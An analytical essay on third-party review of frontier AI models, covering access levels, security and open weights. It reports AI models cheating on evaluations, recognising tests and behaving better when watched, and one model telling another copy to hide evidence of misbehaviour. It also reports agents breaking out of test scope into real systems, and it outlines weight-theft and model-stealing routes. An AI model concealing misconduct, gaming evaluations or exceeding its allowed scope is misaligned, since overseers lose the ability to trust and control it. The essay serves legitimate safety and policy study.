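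METR normally scores attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting those attempts as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, while discarding them gives 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve falls to 50%. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves several informative long tasks with no data, so a wide range of curves fits the rest. Counting the cheating attempts as successes moves the estimate far beyond the lengths at which METR trusts its tasks. Scoring them as failures gives a usable number, but this assumes that a model that cheated could not have done the work honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true.

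METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR relied on the test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR reports that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. It does not say how many cheating attempts it found in the raw chains of thought rather than in the model's actions, so we can't tell what the score would have been without access to the chains of thought. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a clearer case, involving Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo checked whether an earlier model, GPT-5.5,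 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model's correct answers were reassuring, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised the test, compared with none in the control versions. A reviewer who saw only the answers would have had no reason for caution.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected them. If OpenAI detected fewer incidents with a later model, however, that model might have improved or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes that ordinary testing before release cannot show which happened, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

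### When the review takes place

Time is often what outside reviewers lack most. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Urgent investigations can be just as short. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

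Longer reviews take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the review, so reviewers could spend four weeks on a version that nobody will use. Access to successive checkpoints would reduce this problem, because reviewers could prepare their tests on an early version and repeat the important ones on the final one.

Evaluators usually count the days they have for a review back from the model's release date. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, there is no such date, and the review may never begin. A model can do harm before it has any customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test. A model that writes a company's code or works on its internal systems may have more opportunity to cause damage there than it would as a public chatbot.

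The practical objection to reviewing every model is that a developer may train many experimental ones, more than the few qualified people could review. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts gave below-average support to treating internal use like external release. A narrower rule could require review only before a new model is allowed to act on the developer's internal systems without close supervision. Most experiments would then not need review, but reviewers would still need some way to learn that such a model existed.

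### Looking for what the model does not write

The strongest recent argument for white-box access is that models may recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume every model may know it is being tested and may behave better as a result. Reading the chain of thought helps only when the model writes down that it suspects a test.

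Apollo and OpenAI tested whether such suspicions affect behaviour by editing the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. Removing passages in which the model reasoned that it was in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that awareness of a test can change the result. It supports letting reviewers edit a model's reasoning, which standard black-box access does not allow. The experiment did not require access to the model's activations.

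The evidence for letting reviewers read a model's activations comes mainly from Anthropic's own work. Claude Mythos Preview's output showed awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases, while Anthropic's analysis of its internals found unvoiced awareness in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, in this model and an earlier one, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

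Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of tests far less than GPT-5.5 had. The model might have recognised fewer tests, or it might have recognised them without writing so. Reviewers can't tell which from the chain of thought alone.

Apollo Research therefore asks for at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning access, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do so too. More generally, it wants outsiders to have whatever the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo evaluates models for the leading companies and would benefit from these terms, though that does not make its argument wrong.

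It is less certain that reviewers can interpret what they see. The lie detectors of Goyal and colleagues averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, access to hidden layers made the detectors worse, and with the most training data they did about as well as guessing on two of the models. They may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie rather than lying itself. A reviewer looking for deception in a new model has no labelled examples of its lies to train a detector on, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

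Anthropic's 6.5% has a similar weakness. There is no independent record of when the model recognised a test, so nobody can say how many cases the analysis missed or wrongly flagged. When misbehaviour increases after someone suppresses an internal pattern, the increase may be because the intervention disrupted something else in the model. Activations can still give reviewers a reason to investigate, but finding nothing suspicious in them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

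Much of the burden would fall on developers, who would have to build secure ways of giving this access, supervise the reviewers, and accept more risk that secrets leak. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could provide AL2 now with existing protections, but they don't estimate the staff or money it would take. Apollo's parity rule limits the expense somewhat, because it mainly covers tools the company has already built for its own evaluators. But a company that never examines its model's internals would have nothing to share under this rule, so a regulator that relied on parity alone would reward developers for not examining them.

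## How can outside review spread a model's capabilities?

A reviewer may work with a version of a model that has its safeguards turned off, read its raw chain of thought, or learn how the developer trained it. Charnock and colleagues think reviewers are unlikely to leak any of this, and that developers can reduce the risk with precautions other industries already use. But the consequences of a leak depend on what gets out, who receives it, and whether anyone can undo it. The table lists five channels through which capabilities could spread.

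| Channel | What leaks | Who could use it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A working model whose safeguards the thief can remove | Anyone with suitable hardware | No |
| Borrowed or stolen access | Use of a model that stays on the developer's machines | Whoever has the login | Partly: the developer can cancel the login, but users keep the answers they saved |
| Distillation | Enough answers to train another model | Mainly rival developers | Partly: the developer can block the account, but cannot recall a model already trained |
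| Leaked training methods | Knowledge of how to build better models | Mainly rival developers and states | No, though the knowledge goes out of date |
| Published findings | Dangerous answers, or ways around safeguards | Any reader | No, though the developer can sometimes fix the weakness |

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting weights, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. RAND counts one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

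RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy |
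| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in production use; eight independent layers |

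If a developer at SL4 sends its weights to a university at SL2, a thief needs to defeat only the university's security. A visiting reviewer is also a kind of insider, and SL2 does not cover insiders at all. RAND's list of attack routes includes vendors who hold information and people whose access the organisation has approved. A developer should therefore reach at least SL3 before it lets reviewers work closely with the weights, and even then the reviewers should work through software that makes copying hard. Much of the scrutiny described so far is compatible with strict weight security, because reviewers who only send questions and read answers never get access to the weights.

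The size of a leading model's weights also gives some protection. They can fill terabytes, and if output is limited to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a single terabyte. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A limit like this would hardly affect a reviewer who reads text, but it might hinder one who needs to export large sets of activations.

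The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in mid-2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has set out a first version of detailed requirements, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5. Neither is evidence that any developer meets SL5.

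### Borrowed access: Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can lose control of who uses its model even if it protects the weights well. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to large technology companies, a bank and about 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

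Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed person and documents it had seen, that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays more of the account. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials. Details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, helped the group find the model. The source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

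The group avoided cyberattacks and used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. SiliconANGLE says the group may have avoided attacks to escape detection, so its restraint is not strong evidence of good intentions.

Anthropic confirmed much less. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and had no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. A week after Bloomberg's report, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) said Anthropic had reported revoking the access and had no other concerns about access. This implies that someone did have access, but does not confirm the contractor's role or the claim about other models. The bulletin gives the number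 of people as three, but takes that figure from public reporting.

None of these accounts says that anyone took the weights. The group used a model on other people's machines, so Anthropic could shut the group out. But if the model had written working attack code for the group, the group would still have it. That is why the delay matters. If Bloomberg's source was right, the group had two weeks to collect answers, and in that time Anthropic's monitoring either missed the group or did not lead to action.

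The incident is weaker evidence against outside review than it first appears. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* says the person had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company. But companies also hire contractors to evaluate how useful a model's answers are, and the reports do not say whether this work concerned safety. Most people with access to Mythos were not reviewers. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, says that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". A ban on outside review would have left nearly all of them with access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was how easily this incident happened.

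Charnock and colleagues recommend several precautions that fit this case closely, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, and a record of who did what. Each limits how useful a shared login is or how long the sharing goes unnoticed, but none stops a person from sharing one.

A developer can also withdraw hosted access on a much larger scale. In June 2026, Anthropic pulled its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export order, as iTnews reports in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Legitimate users lost access too, so a government's power to cut off misusers can also extend to reviewers. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access, while Cisco and some other early testers kept theirs.

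### Learning from the model's answers

A reviewer who follows every rule about logins may still collect enough answers to train another model. This technique, called distillation, requires many answers, as does a thorough evaluation, so the two can look alike in a developer's records. Reviewers may also receive raw chains of thought, which are better training material than what customers get because they show how the model reached its answers. At Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends limiting how many requests one set of credentials can make. A reviewer who must run thousands of tests needs a higher limit, so the developer has to rely more on monitoring, contracts and trust.

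Token probabilities can also reveal part of a model's structure, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

A language model's last step turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token it might write next, and those scores determine the probabilities. The length of the list is the model's width. The smallest LLaMA model computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 internal numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Similarly, two numbers are enough to locate any point on a flat sheet, even though the room around it has three dimensions. By comparing enough answers, Carlini and colleagues could count the independent directions in the scores, which gave them the width. They could also recover the weights of the last layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

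They recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Charnock and colleagues point out that reviewers with grey-box access could still learn such details, since they may receive the probabilities that the attack requires.

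This was the first attack to extract precise information of this kind from commercial language models, but it did not produce a model anyone could run. For the smallest LLaMA, the last layer holds 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's seven billion. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), looks one layer deeper and can sometimes detect a narrower bottleneck there, which is still information about structure. A model's width may interest a rival, but it is of no use to a criminal who wants help with an attack.

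### Methods and published findings

Training methods are harder to guard than weights because people still know them after they leave the building. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to these methods with the help of 20 experts and identified 44 ways to acquire them, including casual conversation. Some experts said that even the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

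Someone who steals a training method, rather than one model's weights, can use it to improve every model they build afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better methods. Few recipients have the resources to use a full training recipe, but some techniques that developers apply after the main training require so few resources that a small team, or even one person, can use them on a model that is free to download.

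A reviewer who learns a developer's methods can't be made to forget them. Charnock and colleagues warn that reviewers who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The best protection is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. A biologist testing whether a model can help with a pathogen does not need the training recipe, but someone investigating whether training taught the model to deceive may need much of it, so the developer has to accept more risk for that review.

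A reviewer who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters may learn what dangerous help the model can give and how to get around the filters. The reviewer could misuse this knowledge or publish it in good faith. Published findings can reach far more people than a careless conversation, and some are information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm.

How much to publish depends partly on whether anyone can fix the problem first. Carlini and colleagues told every vulnerable service they knew of, got OpenAI's approval before extracting its models' last layers, and deleted the data afterwards. Their paper describes the attack openly and reports that OpenAI and Google had already put defences in place. A developer can likewise repair a filter before a reviewer explains how to defeat it. An accurate answer about making a pathogen more dangerous has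 no comparable fix, so a reviewer can publish the score and the grading method, and show the answers only to a second team or a government body. The loss is that most readers can't check the finding, though a second team still can.

### When the test itself causes harm

Outside tests can also do damage without spreading a model's capabilities. In July 2026, models acted on real systems during two separate sets of outside cyber tests. OpenAI (2026) described both in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* and distinguished them from the break-in at Hugging Face that month.

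AISI began one of the evaluations on 25 July. It instructed models from OpenAI and another company to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It turned off the filters that block cyber requests and gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI told the models which networks they could attack and listed several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

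AISI found 19 events in which a model went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a login token that another company's model had left in public view, and it opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server to the internet that contained code for attacking software inside the simulation. The attempt failed, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the activity within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August.

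The other tests took place at Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for OpenAI. Irregular intended to run them offline and told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error left them connected. One exercise had a fictional target whose name matched a real web domain. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had not finished its audit but had found no effects beyond the site's own data. It had also found related incidents involving other companies' models. Irregular is not new to security. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the firm's chief executive co-authored RAND's 2024 report.

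These incidents caused accidental harm, not diffusion, because nobody gained a new ability. The website's owner suffered an intrusion, but no outsider gained access to the model or learned how to build one. The exposed server came closest to diffusion because a stranger might have found the attack code, but that code exploited a known weakness.

The difference affects which precautions help. Vetting staff or having them sign confidentiality agreements would not have prevented either incident. Proper isolation would have kept Irregular's models off the real website, but it would not stop a contractor from sharing a login. A goal of limiting only diffusion would not cover either incident, so it needs a separate limit on harm during tests.

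AISI stopped the related evaluations, and Irregular paused its own. OpenAI did not announce a general suspension, but said it would review how it identifies risky tests, decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, sets conditions for stopping a test, and learns of incidents. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

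OpenAI also stressed that the tests used reduced safeguards, unlike its public products. But evaluators need reduced safeguards to measure what a model can do, so the incidents are no less serious, and such tests need better containment. Stricter containment can also limit what evaluators learn, because without giving a model internet access, they can't see how it would use the tools that a real attacker would download. And during a suspension, nobody outside the company learns what its newest models can do in a cyberattack.

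### How many reviewers?

Adding reviewers raises both the chance of finding a flaw and the chance of a leak, but at different rates. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw and a 0.5% chance of causing a serious leak. If the reviewers are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds the flaw is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, and the chance of at least one serious leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

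| Reviewers | Chance of a leak | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 30% |
| 6 | 3% | 88% |
| 12 | 6% | 99% |
| 50 | 22% | Almost 100% |

Going from six reviewers to 50 raises the chance of finding the flaw by about 12 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about 19. The first reviewer to add more risk than benefit is the thirteenth if a leak is as bad as missing the flaw, and the seventh if a leak is ten times as bad.

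Assuming that reviewers find flaws independently makes large teams look better at finding them than they are. Suppose that half of all flaws can't be found with the access the developer allows, and that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any other flaw. Each reviewer still finds 30% of all flaws on average. But six reviewers together have only about a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, and 50 reviewers do no better. Giving the same six people deeper access would help more than adding 44 reviewers.

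Leaks aren't independent either. If all the reviewers connect through one contractor's system, a single weakness can expose every account, so the number of reviewers is a poor measure of the risk. The risk also varies between reviewers. The first six are probably the ones the developer trusts most, and one person with the weights can do more damage than many who can only ask the model questions. RAND's experts disagreed even about how many of a developer's own staff should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

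The number of employees with access also matters. Suppose 500 employees have the same access as the reviewers and each poses the same 0.5% risk. The chance of at least one leak is then about 92% without any reviewers, and adding six reviewers raises it by less than one percentage point. The developer would reduce the risk far more by restricting its own staff's access than by turning reviewers away.

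### Dangerous knowledge and trade secrets

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Carlini and colleagues quote, omits the model's size, hardware and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Both reasons may be sincere, but neither shows which of the withheld details are dangerous.

Some information is both commercially valuable and dangerous, such as a cheap technique that makes any downloadable model better at designing pathogens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish such narrow techniques from general improvements in AI. When a general improvement spreads, the company that developed it usually loses money, but they consider it a complex and contested question whether society loses too.

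A reviewer or regulator can ask who could do harm with the information and what else they would need. If only a competitor with thousands of chips could use it, a contract with the reviewer is usually enough, because a court can order compensation for a breach. Compensation can't remedy a biological attack, so information that would help someone carry one out justifies a smaller review team, work only on the developer's premises, and a security check before publication.

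If a developer says a fact is too dangerous to share with a vetted reviewer, even though hundreds of its own employees know it, it should have to explain why the reviewer poses a greater risk than they do. The developer may answer that the reviewer might soon work for a rival, but that is a commercial concern. A regulator could require the developer to state in writing, for each item it withholds, whether it is worried about competition or misuse. A body with security clearance could then check the claims about misuse.

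## Would publishing the weights give better scrutiny?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who scrutinizes the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run white-box tests, repeat another researcher's experiment, and publish the results without asking permission. Models that anyone can download are called open-weight, or open, models, and the rest are called closed.

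*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for scrutiny through published weights. Companies regularly retire closed models, and nobody can then repeat experiments on them, but a downloaded copy lasts as long as someone keeps it. Safeguards can also obstruct research; for example, one team that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, needed a model without filters. And outsiders, including members of groups harmed by a technology, have found problems that its developers missed. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. But the UK's AISI, which also tests closed models, agrees on the research benefit, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions safety research that requires weights, including some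 of AISI's own.

Kapoor and colleagues also list what weights can't show. Researchers need the training data to find out where a bias came from or whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. The weights also don't show how people use the model or what harm it has done.

Publishing the weights gives reviewers full access and probably makes them more likely to find a fault. Another weakness, however, is that by the time they find one, the developer can change only its next model.

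### Why AI differs from open-source software

Programmers have long argued that open-source software is safer because more people look for its flaws. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepts that this has usually been true of software, and of AI so far. But it argues that this may stop being true of some highly capable models, and that developers should therefore not release those models openly, "at least not initially".

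When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can often fix it, and users have a reason to install the fix because the flaw threatens them. A fix that stops a model from helping with a weapon protects people other than the user, and anyone who wants that help will keep the old version. Many faults in a model are also harder to repair than a programming error, because no single line of code causes them.

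Retraining can remove a model's safeguards, often cheaply, and sometimes it isn't even needed. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The publisher of an open model can't respond to misuse on other people's machines. The potential harm from such misuse grows with the model's abilities, so the models that most need scrutiny are also the riskiest to publish.

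### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues reply that a model's ability to do something harmful is not enough to justify keeping it closed. For example, an open model may explain facts about a pathogen that are already on the internet. They propose assessing marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people can already do with existing technology or closed models. In early 2024, they applied their six-step test to two kinds of misuse.

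| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already make such images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove known images |
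| Evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use of open models | Many real cases; open models make it much easier to target a particular person |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools; attackers gain no dramatic advantage | People will keep misusing models that are already public |
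| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make the studies wrong.

The answer changes as models improve, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Their low rating for software flaws, given in 2024, assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023, all in closed models. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that by October an open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had exploited security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases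 for about $1,000 each. Finding the marginal risk would still require knowing what the same attacks cost with a closed model or a skilled person, but the 2024 rating is too old to answer the question.

A series of releases can also pass the test even if the same total increase in danger would have failed as a single step. Suppose each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the best one already available, an increase everyone considers negligible. After ten releases, the danger has grown by 63%. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well. The test was never meant to be the only basis for a release decision, since it doesn't account for the benefits of openness or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

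### Alternatives to release

Seger and colleagues suggest several ways to get outside evaluation without publishing the weights. In a gated download, the developer gives the weights to a few vetted groups, who run the model on their own hardware. This comes closest to the freedom of an open model, but LLaMA leaked after being shared this way. A research API can also let approved reviewers fine-tune the model, though the developer may restrict what they do with it.

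Their other proposals need less access. Developers could draw on a shared community of professional red-teamers, including specialists from high-risk fields. They could also release a series of increasingly large versions through an API and watch how people misuse each one before offering the next. If a version needs many new safeguards, that is a warning against ever publishing its weights, because users could then remove all the safeguards.

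Developers could also pay members of the public who report new safety failures. An early trial by OpenAI, which offered $20,000 in API credit as prizes, drew more than 1,500 submissions about ChatGPT. The submissions seem to have contained little that OpenAI's own testers had not already found, but they showed which routes of attack were most common.

None of these methods fully replaces the independence that open weights provide. Seger and colleagues point out that a company that controls access can pick a "friendly" auditor. They suggest that governments consider requiring audits of large and potentially dangerous models, and they want auditors to publish their reports or share them with a government overseer.

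### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first attack the model as a capable misuser would. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker who has technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

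First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. Then they trained one version for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking exercises in which the model had to break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string.

The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's three other tests. One of those three asked for the error in an unpublished lab procedure. Neither model reached 36.4% on it, the warning level OpenAI had set based on the scores of 12 scientists.

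The hacking version improved little. Like every other model tested, it failed to complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

After this training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, though often by small margins. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their training sets were small and they did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

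Outside experts reviewed this work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the data and methods, and an hour to question the paper's authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. For example, it added a new troubleshooting test whose answers could not have leaked into the training data, and gave the model more practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

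OpenAI rejected the other three urgent recommendations and published its reasons. Reviewers wanted it to let the model make several attempts and choose the best one in every evaluation, but OpenAI thought this would reveal little. It gave the same reason for not calculating how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. Reviewers also wanted it to stop using a particular biology test as a threshold, which OpenAI thought would leave a major gap.

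SecureBio also tested the retrained model, and OpenAI's two documents describe the outcome differently. The model card says the model remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Wallace and colleagues report that it did about as well as o3 on average across four SecureBio tests, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. The model card covers a wider set of tasks, including manual red-teaming, which may explain the difference. The discrepancy still matters because OpenAI's argument for release relied partly on the model being weaker than o3.

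Two stronger open models appeared after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI made those comparisons itself and concluded that gpt-oss no longer advanced the frontier much. A competitor's release had thus lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making it safer. The outsiders could improve the method but had no vote when OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level.

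Since the weights are now public, sceptics can try the attack themselves. Few can afford to, though, and OpenAI withheld the retrained weights and published only a general outline of its method.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

An attacker cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

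The researchers searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A less strict version used a small language model to check whether some of the flagged documents were about the unwanted subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

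The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier defences, such as the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues attacked, suppress knowledge after training and had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of retraining.

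Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. A second defence helped with this, but none of the methods withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. The models were also small, and the questions tested harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI tried a milder measure, with less encouraging results. It roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut this way. The two results are compatible, since a model that sees a fact half as often may still learn it. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, which depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. A developer that removed all the training data useful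 for hacking would also lose much of the programming skill its customers want.

As a compromise, a developer could publish a filtered model for anyone to study and reserve the unfiltered one for a few vetted reviewers. The public could look for bias, deception and many other faults, but would learn little about the biological danger of the unfiltered version.

### What does a few months of containment buy?

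Open models are close behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its general index of capability. The previous October, it had estimated the lag at three months.

The estimated gap is somewhat longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The methods differ, so these figures don't establish a trend. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, also objects that such comparisons use simple standard setups instead of the coding tools that models learn to use in training.

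The lag also does not guarantee that open models will match a particular closed one on schedule. Claude Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat that jump. The Decoder reports that AISI and its US counterpart tested the open model Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models at attacking software. But it was ahead of earlier open models, and its safeguards did not block such work.

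The lag before everyone has these abilities exists partly because the leading developers keep their weights private. This weakens the argument that a developer may as well publish now and get the scrutiny because the abilities will spread within months anyway. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been no lag, and defenders would have lost the head start that Project Glasswing was meant to give them. The lag figures also count from a model's release, so they exclude any time the developer spent reviewing it beforehand.

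The four-month delay helps more against hacking than against biological weapons. In that time, a software company can fix many flaws if it has access to the closed model or is told what that model found, but four months is very little time to develop a vaccine or prepare for an epidemic. To guard against biological weapons, developers would need a longer delay or a model that never acquired the relevant knowledge.

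The lag also limits how long a developer can cite the spread of capabilities as a reason to refuse reviewers. Once an open model can do the same dangerous things, a leak of the older closed model adds much less risk. After checking that the old model has no dangerous ability that the open one lacks, the developer could widen access considerably or even publish the weights, which would give researchers a former frontier model to study within a year or so. The developer might still refuse for commercial reasons.

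### What open models can teach about closed ones

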